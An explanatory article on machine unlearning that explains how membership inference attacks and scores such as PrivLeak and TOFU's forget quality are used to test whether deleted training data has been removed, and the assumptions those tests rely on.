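# Membership inference and the assumptions behind privacy tests of machine unlearning

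## What unlearning is and how membership inference is used to test it

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a machine learning model, usually without retraining it from scratch. The data may be the records of a person who has withdrawn consent, a copyrighted book, or examples that turned out to be wrong. Such data is simple to erase from a database but hard to erase from a model, because training blends all the examples into one set of numerical parameters. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explained in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that nobody has a practical way to measure how much a single example contributed to a neural network's parameters, and that every step of training depends on all the steps before it.

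Evaluators commonly use membership inference to test whether an unlearning method has worked. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the guesses do no better than chance on the deleted records, evaluators treat that as evidence that the method worked. The strength of this evidence depends on what they compared the deleted records with.

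### Why people want data out of a model

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants. Some participants had withdrawn, so researchers could no longer use their data, but thousands of classifiers trained on the collection already existed. Privacy laws in the European Union, California and Canada also contain a right to erasure, though it is less clear how far that right applies to trained models. The paper cites legal scholars who thought that, under some readings of the law, continuing to use a system trained directly on deleted data could be illegal.

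Privacy is only one motive for unlearning. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) listed mislabelled, systematically biased and deliberately poisoned data as further reasons for deletion, and *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) added copyrighted and harmful text in large language models. The motive affects which test is appropriate. Membership inference detects traces of individual records. Poisoned records can also make a model behave badly on inputs that were never in its training data, and Goel and colleagues pointed out that membership inference does not measure this broader damage.

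### The sets and the models

Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients to predict who will return to hospital within a month. Later, 100 of these patients withdraw their records, which become the *forget set*. The other 9,900 records, which the clinic may still use, are the *retain set*. The clinic can also use 100 records that were never in the training data as a *holdout set*, a comparison group of non-members.

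The clinic trained the *original model* on all 10,000 records. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the *unlearned model*. If the clinic instead ran the same training procedure from scratch on only the 9,900 retained records, it would get the *retrained model*, which some papers call the oracle, retain or gold-standard model. Anything the retrained model reveals about the 100 patients comes from other people's records, because theirs were not used to train it.

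Retraining is the plainest form of *exact unlearning*. Ginart and colleagues gave a formal definition. Let D be the training data, A the training algorithm, and D₋ᵢ the data without record i. A deletion operation R is exact if

R(D, A(D), i) has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the records. Two training runs on the same 9,900 records would yield somewhat different models. So, as Bourtoule and colleagues noted, comparing two models' parameters does not show whether they had the same training data.

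Some exact methods avoid retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, trained one model on each, and combined the models' predictions by vote or a similar rule. When someone withdraws, only the model for that person's shard needs retraining, and saved checkpoints shorten that retraining. With 20 shards, deletion was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, deletion was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy (counting any of the model's top five guesses) fell by about 19 points, though starting from an already trained network reduced that loss. Sharding also stopped helping once the number of requests reached about three times the number of shards, so it would not help a clinic with 20 shards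 and 100 withdrawals.

Ginart and colleagues found another method for k-means, an algorithm that groups data points around centres, by rounding the centres to a coarse grid. Removing one point usually leaves the rounded centres unchanged, so nothing needs to be recomputed. This method and a second one averaged more than a hundredfold speed-up across six datasets, but neither carries over directly to a large neural network.

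*Approximate*, or inexact, unlearning aims for a model close to the exact result. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the aim as roughly the same outputs with much less computation. GradDiff, a method for language models, trains the original model further to increase its errors on the forget set and reduce them on the retain set. Nothing in the method ensures that training stops at the model retraining would have produced. Deep networks generally lack theoretical guarantees of this, so researchers rely on empirical tests, as Goel and colleagues observed.

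### Telling members from non-members by their loss

A model's *loss* on a record measures how far its prediction was from the truth. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. If the clinic's model gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened to a patient, the loss is about 0.11. If it gave 0.4, the loss is about 0.92. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the training records, so these records tend to have lower losses than similar records it wasn't trained on. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses this difference for membership inference attacks. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold.

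The example below uses six patients and invented losses to show the arithmetic. The holdout losses are the same across the three models only to keep the sums easy.

| Patient | Set | Loss, original model | Loss, unlearned model | Loss, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forget | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | Forget | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | Forget | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| D | Holdout | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
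| E | Holdout | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F | Holdout | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

On the original model with a threshold of 0.5, the attack flags A, B and D. It correctly flags two of the three members, a *true positive rate* of 2/3, and wrongly flags one of the three non-members, a *false positive rate* of 1/3. Raising the threshold can catch more members but can also flag more non-members. At 0.35, the attack flags only A and B, so the rates are 2/3 and 0. At 1.0, it flags all three members but also D and E, so the rates are 1 and 2/3.

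The *AUC* (area under the curve that plots one rate against the other) removes the need to pick a threshold. For this attack, it equals the chance that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member. Three members and three non-members make nine pairs. A and B each have a lower loss than D, E and F, while C has a lower loss than only F, so the member has the lower loss in seven pairs. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

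Yeom and colleagues linked the attack's success to overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data. They defined an attacker's *advantage* as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For a simple attack on a classifier, they proved that the advantage equals the gap in error between new and training data. If a classifier is right about 95% of its training patients and 85% of new ones, this attack has an advantage of 0.10. They also constructed models that generalise well but still leak membership almost perfectly, so a small gap does not prove privacy.

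An attack's average accuracy can hide how reliably it identifies individual members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports that the threshold attack was 60% accurate against a standard image classifier, on a balanced set of members and non-members. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable. When its false positive rate was limited to 0.1%, it found no members at all. The opposite case is more worrying for a clinic, because an attack that identified one patient in a thousand with certainty and guessed at random on the rest would have an average accuracy close to chance. The paper therefore recommends reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

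### How an attack became a test

Membership inference against machine learning models goes back to Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They could see only a model's outputs, so they trained "shadow models" to imitate it, using data they chose. Because they knew which records were in each shadow model's training data, they could train a classifier to tell members from non-members by the outputs alone. They then applied the classifier to the target model. On retail transaction data, its median accuracy was 94% against models from Google's training service and 74% against Amazon's. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it exceeded 70%. Revealing membership can be damaging by itself, because if a model sets the dose of a drug for some disease, knowing that a patient's record helped train it can reveal that the patient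 has the disease.

Shokri and colleagues studied the attack as a threat, but researchers on unlearning soon began using it to test deletion, reasoning that a successful deletion should turn a member into a non-member. *Learn to Forget* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed a "forgetting rate", which it called the first uniform metric for unlearning. The rate is the increase in the number of forget-set records that the attack labels non-members, divided by the number it labelled members before unlearning. In the table, with the threshold at 0.5, the attack labels A and B members and C a non-member for the original model. For the unlearned model it labels all three non-members, so the forgetting rate is (3 − 1)/2, or 100%.

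That perfect score doesn't reflect how the attack treats real non-members. The same rule still flags D, whose record the clinic never used. A deleted patient should look like other outsiders, some of whom have low losses. In 2022, Goel and colleagues listed membership inference among the popular measures of forgetting, describing it as an attempt to tell deleted samples from similar unseen ones. The other measures were how long a model takes to relearn the deleted data and how similar its weights or outputs are to those of a retrained model.

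### Comparing records within one model, or models on the same records

Privacy scores for unlearning use two kinds of comparison. An evaluator can compare the forget set with the holdout set on a single model, or compare the unlearned model with the retrained one on the forget set.

For the comparison within one model, the evaluator runs the attack on the unlearned model, treating the forget set as supposed members and the holdout set as non-members. In the table, A and B now each have a lower loss than E and F, and C has a lower loss than F. Five of the nine pairs are correct, so the AUC has fallen from 0.78 to 0.56, which is as close to 0.5 as nine pairs without ties allow. Evaluators still use this comparison. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats an AUC of 0.50 as random guessing and a lower AUC as a weaker membership signal. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*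 (2026) also treats values near 50% as chance level, but cautions that no set of such attacks can certify the absence of leakage.

A lower AUC is better only down to about 0.5. If the unlearning method had raised the losses of A, B and C to 3, 4 and 5, the AUC would be 0, and an attacker who reversed the rule would identify all three patients.

The comparison within one model needs forget and holdout records that are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that they are drawn independently from one distribution. Under Yeom and colleagues' definition of membership inference, when members and non-members come from the same distribution, a record by itself carries no information about its membership. An attacker who has not consulted the model can then only guess at random, so any success above chance must come from the model.

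The argument fails without the condition. People who withdraw from a clinic may not be a random sample of its patients. If most of them are young with short, simple histories, and the holdout patients are old with complicated ones, the forget set may have lower losses than the holdout set in every model, including one trained without the forget set. The AUC then reflects both the difference between the two groups of patients and any remaining effect of training on the forget set.

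Comparing models on the same patients' records avoids this problem. In the table, the average loss of A, B and C is 0.77 in the unlearned model and 0.90 in the retrained one, so the unlearned model still fits them slightly better. That could be a remnant of the original training or ordinary variation between training runs, and three patients and one retrained model are too few to tell which. According to *SMI* (2026), evaluators commonly regard the retrained model as the optimal result of unlearning and measure how far the unlearned model is from it in parameters, outputs or confidence.

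Many scores combine the two ideas by running the same attack on both models and taking the difference. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) states that most of the unlearning literature uses the gap in attack accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. In the table, the AUC is 0.56 for the unlearned model and 4/9, or 0.44, for the retrained one. PrivLeak, the privacy score in the MUSE benchmark, is a relative gap of this kind. Forget quality, from the TOFU benchmark, instead tests whether the two models' outputs on the forget set differ statistically.

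All of these need the retrained model, but people usually choose approximate unlearning to avoid retraining. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) points out that only the model's provider has the full access needed to make a comparison with a retrained model, so a patient cannot check the clinic's work this way.

Dorna and colleagues, who built a common software framework for testing unlearning in language models, wrote that privacy metrics often assume either perfectly i.i.d. holdout data or a retrained model, "limiting their practical usefulness in real-world settings". They compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and gave each method 27 tuning trials. During tuning they measured only how much of the forget set the model retained and how useful it remained, reasoning that a developer would have neither such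 holdout data nor a retrained model. They could add privacy scores at the end because the setting was artificial. They had retrained models, and they generated new holdout authors with the same prompts and language model that had produced the originals.

GradDiff ranked first of the eight methods on forgetting and usefulness alone, but last when privacy was included, because it had pushed the model far from the retrained one. A developer with no holdout data and no retrained model would have had only the ranking that put GradDiff first.

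## Stating exactly what "removed" is supposed to mean

Suppose the clinic tells the 100 patients who withdrew that their data is gone from its model. Nobody can check this claim, because it doesn't specify what anyone would observe if it were false. To make it testable, the clinic has to specify which records it means, what an observer may examine, which model the unlearned one should resemble, and how much the two may differ. Researchers specify these things through a guessing game or a limit on how successful any possible attack can be.

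### The membership game

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe a game between a challenger, who trains the model and unlearns the data, and an adversary, who guesses. Split into single moves, it goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set from a data distribution 𝒟 (for the clinic, its population of patients) and trains the original model.
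2. The challenger chooses some of the training records as the forget set and applies the unlearning method.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the forget set. On tails, the challenger draws a record from 𝒟 that was not in the training set.
4. The adversary receives this record and the unlearned model, but not the result of the toss. The adversary also knows 𝒟, the training algorithm and the unlearning method, and so can train and unlearn other models for practice.
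5. The adversary guesses heads or tails, and wins if the guess is right.

Random guessing wins half the time. An adversary who reliably does better has found some difference between forget-set records and new ones.

As in any comparison within one model, that difference can be attributed to the model only if the two kinds of record share a distribution. Move 2 can break this condition even though moves 1 and 3 draw the training records and the new records from 𝒟, because the challenger may choose any subset of the training set. Suppose that 80% of the patients who withdrew are under 40, against 20% of the new patients. An adversary who says "heads" for everyone under 40 and "tails" for everyone else wins 80% of the rounds without looking at the model. In their experiments, Hayes and colleagues unlearned 200 random images from one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten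 classes, and drew the non-members from the same class.

### A limit on every possible attack

The game scores one adversary at a time. In a definition that covers all adversaries at once, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, borrowed from differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give a version called *(ε, δ)-unlearning*. An unlearning method satisfies it if, for every set R of possible models,

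P(unlearned model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in R) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Setting ε and δ to 0 gives exact unlearning. A larger ε lets the probabilities differ by a larger factor, and δ allows a small extra difference on top.

Guo and colleagues require the inequality to hold for every training set and every record, so it is a claim about the method in general. Triantafillou and colleagues require it only for one fixed training set and forget set, so their claim is limited to how the method handles that case.

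Neither version is defined by the distance between two models' parameters. Guo and colleagues show why with a linear model in which each training record affects only its own weight. If the model is trained without the seventh record, the seventh weight is exactly zero. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 produces a model very close to the retrained one, yet anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the record was in the training data.

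The limit on attacks follows in one step. An attack examines a model and answers either "this model once learned from the forget set" or "it never did". Let R be the set of models that get the first answer. The attack's true positive rate is then the probability that the unlearned model is in R, and its false positive rate is the probability that the retrained model is in R. Putting these into the inequality gives

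true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

This covers attacks that use only a model's outputs, because the outputs are computed from the model. It also covers attacks that add their own randomness, because averaging over that randomness preserves the inequality.

If ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack that mistakes 1% of retrained models for unlearned ones can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of unlearned models, since e is about 2.718. With δ = 0.01 the limit would be 3.7%, so δ needs to be well below the false positive rate that matters. The swapped inequality restricts attacks with high false positive rates. Together, the two inequalities still allow an attack to be right 73% of the time on equal numbers of unlearned and retrained models. At ε = 5 they guarantee almost nothing, because they allow an attack to be right more than 99% of the time.

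These false positives come from showing the forget records to a retrained model. In the membership game, they come from showing new records to the unlearned model. If the guarantee holds for every training set, and δ = 0, three steps connect the two rates:

- The attack flags forget records on the unlearned model at most e^ε times as often as on the retrained model.
- The retrained model has seen neither the forget records nor the new ones. If both come from one distribution, the attack flags them equally often on that model.
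- The attack flags new records on the retrained model at most e^ε times as often as on the unlearned model.

The true positive rate in the game is therefore at most e^(2ε) times the false positive rate, which raises the limit in the example from 2.7% to about 7.4%. The middle step depends on the shared distribution. Without that distribution, no value of ε limits the adversary's score, as the rule about patients under 40 shows.

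### Why a successful attack says more than a failed one

The inequality also lets us use an attack's results to put a lower bound on ε. If an attack flags 10% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones, and δ = 0, then ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. This one attack is enough to refute a claim that ε is 1, provided that the rates come from enough runs to rule out chance.

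In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) turned this reasoning into an audit with a controlled error rate. In each run, their auditor randomly chooses which batches of data the model will learn and then unlearn, and which to leave out entirely. The auditor then tries to recover the choice from the unlearned model. On image and text data, the audit gave very small lower bounds on ε for methods with mathematical guarantees, but often gave bounds above 50 for methods without them, such as extra training on the retain set. Bounds this high are possible because the auditor guesses about many batches at once and would be extremely unlikely to get nearly all of them right if ε were small.

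A small lower bound does not show that ε is small. The definition covers every set R, while an attack tries only one or a few, so another attack might succeed where this one failed. Triantafillou and colleagues found, for example, that some unlearning methods produced outputs more tightly bunched than those of retrained models, and that an attack with a single threshold could not easily tell the two apart.

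Suppose that retrained models assign a patient's true outcome probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, while unlearned models always assign between 0.58 and 0.62. Any single threshold that catches all the unlearned models also flags more than half of the retrained ones. A rule that flags only values between 0.58 and 0.62 still catches every unlearned model but flags only about 7% of the retrained ones. An evaluator who tried only the single threshold would see a weak attack and might pass the method. Hayes and colleagues make the general point that when an attack is far from the best possible, its failure is little evidence that the unlearning worked.

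### Four different claims

"Removed" can refer to at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The records have no influence on the model | A reliable difference between unlearned and retrained models |
| Nobody can detect that the records were members | An attack that tells them from comparable non-members |
| Nobody can extract the text | A prompt that makes the model reproduce it |
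| The model has no knowledge of the content | Correct answers to questions about it |

The first claim implies the second for an observer who sees only the unlearned model, as long as the deletion requests did not depend on earlier models. The second does not imply the first, because a hundred young patients could together shift the model's predictions for young people even if no attack could identify any one of them.

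A model can still produce a deleted text even after all of that text's influence has been removed. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages (a token is a word or a piece of one) whose second half a trained language model could reproduce exactly when given the first. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the retrained model completed about 1%. So even with full retraining, the result depends on what the evaluator counts as a copy of the deleted text.

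Knowledge is even harder to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical person whose records the developer has removed by retraining. A user who enters that person's address and demographic details may still get a correct guess about that person's health, because the model learned from similar people. The clinic's retrained model would do this by design, since its purpose is to predict outcomes for patients who weren't in its training data.

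Conversely, a developer can filter a passage out of a model's outputs while the training data continues to influence the model. Bogen and colleagues call this *suppression*, as opposed to *removal*, and point out that the filter itself may need to recognise the content it blocks. Suppression probably would not satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove training data, but it might be enough for a publisher concerned only about copied passages. Guo and colleagues likewise accept that weaker notions than their own may meet a data owner's expectations. The clinic's patients withdrew their records from use, so the first claim is closest to what they asked for.

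### When deletion requests depend on the model

The first claim uses the retrained model as its standard, but several papers argue that even perfect retraining can fail to protect people. One reason is that people may decide to delete their data because of something the model did. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who sees no reason to withdraw until a language model starts to repeat her personal information several updates later. In another example, a guild of romance authors votes on whether all its members should request deletion. Requests are *adaptive* when they respond to earlier versions of the model, and *collective* when people coordinate them.

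Ginart and colleagues' definition of exact unlearning assumed that people choose what to delete independently of the model. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows what can happen when they don't, using a "model" that publishes the sum of its data. The data is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, so the first published sum is −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and if it is positive, everyone with a positive number does. Only 2 remains in the first case and only −2 in the second, so the sum published after deletion reveals whether the deleted data included −1 or 1.

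Someone who knows this pattern but sees only the sum after deletion can work out whether the deleted data included −1 or 1. The remaining records reveal this even after perfect retraining, because they depend on who chose to leave. The paper also proves more generally that, for some exact unlearning method, an adversary who designs the pattern of requests can identify a record deleted at step i, for any i above 3, with a probability of at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is over 99% at the tenth step.

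Chourasia and Shah therefore propose a different standard, under which the model after deletion should be hard to distinguish from something that never depended on the deleted record, even indirectly through other people's requests. They prove that meeting this standard under adaptive requests also requires some privacy for the remaining records, which could otherwise encode the deleted one.

However, in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out that the new standard rules out simple services such as an exact running total or a public noticeboard from which people can remove their messages. When requests do not depend on earlier outputs, the retraining standard remains sound against an observer who sees one model after deletion. A clinic can therefore reasonably use it if patients leave because they are moving away, but a chatbot company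 has less reason to rely on it if users ask for deletion after seeing their own details in the chatbot's output.

Chourasia and Shah raise two further objections, though both apply more to how people have written definitions based on retraining than to retraining itself. First, some unlearning methods store intermediate results to speed up later deletions. Such a method can satisfy a guarantee about each published model and still leak the deleted record gradually over many releases. Retraining from scratch on only the retained records avoids this because it needs no stored results. Second, a fixed, untrained model reveals nothing about anybody but fails the test because it doesn't resemble a retrained model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a definition that allows for this case. It compares the unlearned model with the output of a reference algorithm that uses only the retain set but need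 not be ordinary retraining.

Because organisations also store results, a definition of removal should specify how much of an organisation's system it covers. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare the real world with an ideal one in which the person never shared any data. They require that, after deletion, the organisation's entire memory and everything outsiders have seen have almost the same probability distribution as in the ideal world. A clinic that retrained its model but had already passed the records to a research partner would not meet this definition. The definition is also much stricter than one that covers only models, and Cohen and colleagues note that it too rules out exact totals and noticeboards. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, offer a weaker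 version that treats compliance with a deletion request as separate from privacy. According to Cohen and colleagues, perfect retraining satisfies this version.

### What deletions can reveal about other people

Retraining can also expose people who never asked to leave. Cohen and colleagues' first example is the median. Suppose a system publishes the median age of five patients aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, which is 40. The patient aged 60 then withdraws, and the system recalculates. With an even number of patients, it publishes the lower of the two middle values, so the deletion reveals that one of the remaining patients is 30.

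The paper acknowledges that an exact median reveals somebody's age even before any deletion, so its main result concerns a task that a system can perform once with strong privacy. The dataset contains ordinary records and some blank tokens that the attacker controls. The system must approximately answer a batch of counting questions about the ordinary records, and the number of tokens determines which batch. A single release answers few enough questions that random noise can protect individuals. But each time the attacker deletes a token, the system retrains and can end up answering a new batch. Eventually the attacker has enough answers to reconstruct almost all the ordinary records. The number of tokens needed can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

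This proves that a definition that perfect retraining satisfies cannot, by itself, guarantee privacy for the people whose records remain. It does not show that retraining an ordinary classifier would leak nearly as much, because the researchers designed the task so that deletions would reveal new answers. The risk is clearest when an organisation publishes many updated results and the attacker can choose which records to delete between updates.

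To address this risk, Cohen and colleagues propose a definition, *undeleted-safe*. An attacker who watches the whole series of updates should learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first output and the deleted values revealed. An exact sum passes, because anyone who knows the old sum and the deleted number can calculate the new sum without seeing the other records. A system that publishes one median and then ignores every deletion request also passes. The definition protects people whose records remain rather than those whose records are deleted, so it could supplement the retraining standard but not replace it. Cohen and colleagues add that some existing unlearning algorithms, designed with retraining as their goal, also satisfy the new definition.

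### Why the final weights cannot settle the matter

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raises a different problem: training with and without a record can produce the same model. Neural networks usually learn in small steps, each based on an average over a small batch of records. Two different batches can give almost the same average, and so almost the same step.

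A dishonest provider could exploit this. Suppose the clinic has kept a log of every training step. For each batch that contained a withdrawn patient's record, it finds a batch without that record that would have produced nearly the same step, and logs that batch instead. An inspector who recalculates the steps finds that they match, within the small error expected between different computers. The log now seems to show training without the patient, although the clinic has not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They conclude that removal is a property of the procedure that produced a model, and that nobody can establish it from the final weights or even from the sequence of weights during training.

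This is a serious objection to any definition that calls a model unlearned because its weights are close to those of some retrained model. It is less serious for (ε, δ)-unlearning, which already compares procedures by how likely they are to produce each possible model. Thudi and colleagues accept that methods with such guarantees are rigorous, but insist that somebody must also check that the provider ran the method it claims. They argue that a provider could also make the two distributions match by manipulating how it selects batches, so the check has to cover batch selection.

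It is less certain how practical forging would be. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless somebody has engineered the data for that purpose. Forging would then take deliberate effort, though a provider that wants to avoid retraining might be willing to make it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs of unlearning, with defences against two published forging methods. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on retraining as generally impossible to audit, and uses a test of statistical independence instead.

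Retraining still has a practical advantage here, because its procedure is easy to describe and an inspector knows to check that the deleted records never enter the training run. But even a perfect inspection of that run would not tell the patients whether a copy of their records remains elsewhere. Garg and colleagues observe that an organisation cannot in general prove deletion to a user, because it could always have kept a secret copy.

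## Computing the standard privacy scores

Researchers who unlearn language models rarely estimate ε. Most report PrivLeak, forget quality, or how well a membership inference attack does on the unlearned model. Each takes only a short calculation, but the evaluator's choices in that calculation can change a result from pass to fail.

### PrivLeak

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced PrivLeak in *MUSE* as one part of a six-part benchmark for language models. For the News half of the benchmark, they collected BBC articles from after August 2023 and divided them at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. They started from LLaMA-2 7B, which was released before those articles appeared. They trained one copy further on the forget and retain sets to produce the original model, and another on the retain set alone to produce the retrained model. Retraining was feasible because they repeated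 only this last stage, not the training of LLaMA-2 itself.

The calculation begins with a statistic called *Min-K% Prob*. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a passage, given the text before it. Min-K% Prob takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set S, and averages their logarithms:

Min-K% Prob = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(token | text before it), summed over the tokens in S.

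Suppose a sentence from one article has ten tokens and K is 20, so only the two least likely tokens count, perhaps a surname and a sum of money. A model that never trained on the article gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10, and the average logarithm is about −3.1. A model that did train on it might give its two least likely tokens 0.30 and 0.50, for an average of about −0.95. Both models give the common words high probabilities, so leaving those words out makes the difference between the models clearer.

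The next step is to compute the AUC between the forget and holdout passages. For the clinic's patients, a high AUC meant that the attack recognised members. MUSE reverses this scale by defining the AUC as the chance that the model fits a random forget passage worse than a random holdout passage. An AUC near 0 therefore means strong memory of the forget set, and an AUC near 1 means that the model now assigns the forget passages abnormally low probability.

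The evaluator calculates this AUC on the unlearned model and again on the retrained model, and then takes the relative gap:

PrivLeak = (AUC unlearned − AUC retrained) / AUC retrained.

A negative score indicates under-unlearning and a positive one over-unlearning. Lee and colleagues count anything between −5% and +5% as a pass. They divide by the retrained model's AUC instead of aiming for an AUC of 0.5 because the forget and holdout sets may differ for reasons unrelated to training.

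In MUSE's orientation, the AUCs for the six patients are 2/9 for the original model, 4/9 for the unlearned model and 5/9 for the retrained model. PrivLeak is therefore −60% for the original model and −20% for the unlearned one. Reversing the AUC gives +75% and +25% for the same losses. The size of the score changes as well as its sign because the denominator, the retrained model's AUC, also changes.

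### The results on News

The retrained model's AUC on News was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The original model's AUC was close to 0, so the attack separated forget from holdout articles almost perfectly. The table lists the published PrivLeak scores and the AUC each implies. The last column gives each model's score, out of 100, for answering questions about the retained articles.

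| Model | PrivLeak | Implied AUC | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Task vector | −99.8% | 0.00 | 55.8 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | −96.1% | 0.02 | 44.8 |
| NPO with KL penalty | −95.8% | 0.02 | 45.4 |
| Gradient ascent | +5.2% | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| NPO | +24.4% | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain training | +105.8% | 0.97 | 40.5 |
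| Gradient ascent with retain training (GradDiff) | +108.1% | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| Who's Harry Potter | +109.6% | 0.99 | 28.3 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) does the same but makes smaller updates once the forget text is much less likely than it was under the original model. The KL penalty keeps outputs on retained text close to the original model's. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter shifts the model's predictions away from those of a copy overfitted to the forget set.

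None of the eight methods passed. Three left the original model's memory of the forget articles almost intact, and three overshot so far that an attacker could identify those articles by how badly the model fitted them. Because the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, PrivLeak can only range from −100% to about +113%, so these six methods are each close to one end of the scale.

Gradient ascent came closest to the band, missing it by 0.2 percentage points, but it left the model unable to answer any questions about the retained articles. Such a model probably fits all news articles badly, which makes forget and holdout articles look alike and moves the AUC towards 0.5. A PrivLeak near zero therefore means little unless the model still works.

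The band covers AUCs from about 0.447 to 0.494, so a model with an AUC of exactly 0.5, on which this attack does no better than random guessing, would score +6.4% and fail.

### Why PrivLeak scores from different papers disagree

Lee and colleagues reported −95.8% for NPO with a KL penalty. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reported +87.0% on the same benchmark for a method with the same description. Gradient-based unlearning goes from removing too little to removing too much as it continues, so different settings and stopping points can easily produce a gap this large. Lee and colleagues stopped a run when the model became less useful than the retrained one, or after ten passes through the data.

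The choice of retrained model also affects the score. By the formula, a retrained model compared with itself must score 0. Di Gennaro and colleagues report that theirs scored −4.7% on News and +8.2% on the Books half of the benchmark, presumably because the reference AUC came from another retrained model or another evaluation run. If so, a model never trained on the forget set barely stayed within the allowance on News and failed on Books.

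Some papers also change the formula. *SALAD* (2025), a benchmark for models that help design computer hardware, defines PrivLeak as the plain difference between the two AUCs. For the clinic's unlearned model, this gives −0.11 instead of −20%. *DUSK* (2025) keeps the relative gap but replaces the statistic with *Min-K%++*, which adjusts each token's log-probability for the mean and spread of log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary at that position.

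Papers sometimes misinterpret the score's sign. *Nullify* (2026) describes one method at −100% on News as having overcorrected past the retrained model, and another at −99.8% as having barely changed the original. Under MUSE's convention, only the second description can be right. The MUSE paper labels the +109.6% for Who's Harry Potter as under-unlearning, which contradicts its own convention. Readers can resolve such cases by looking up the original model's score. Because that model remembers the forget set, its score shows which end of the scale indicates memory.

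### Forget quality

Forget quality compares two models on the same questions and needs no holdout set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a set of invented authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs. The three forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors (40, 200 and 400 questions).

For each question, the evaluator calculates a *truth ratio*, which is the average probability of five wrong answers, written in the same format as the right one, divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right answer. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Maini and colleagues raise each probability to the power of one over the answer's length. They use a paraphrase because training may have inflated the probability of the exact wording. A model could stop producing that wording and still assign a higher probability to the right answer than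 to the wrong ones.

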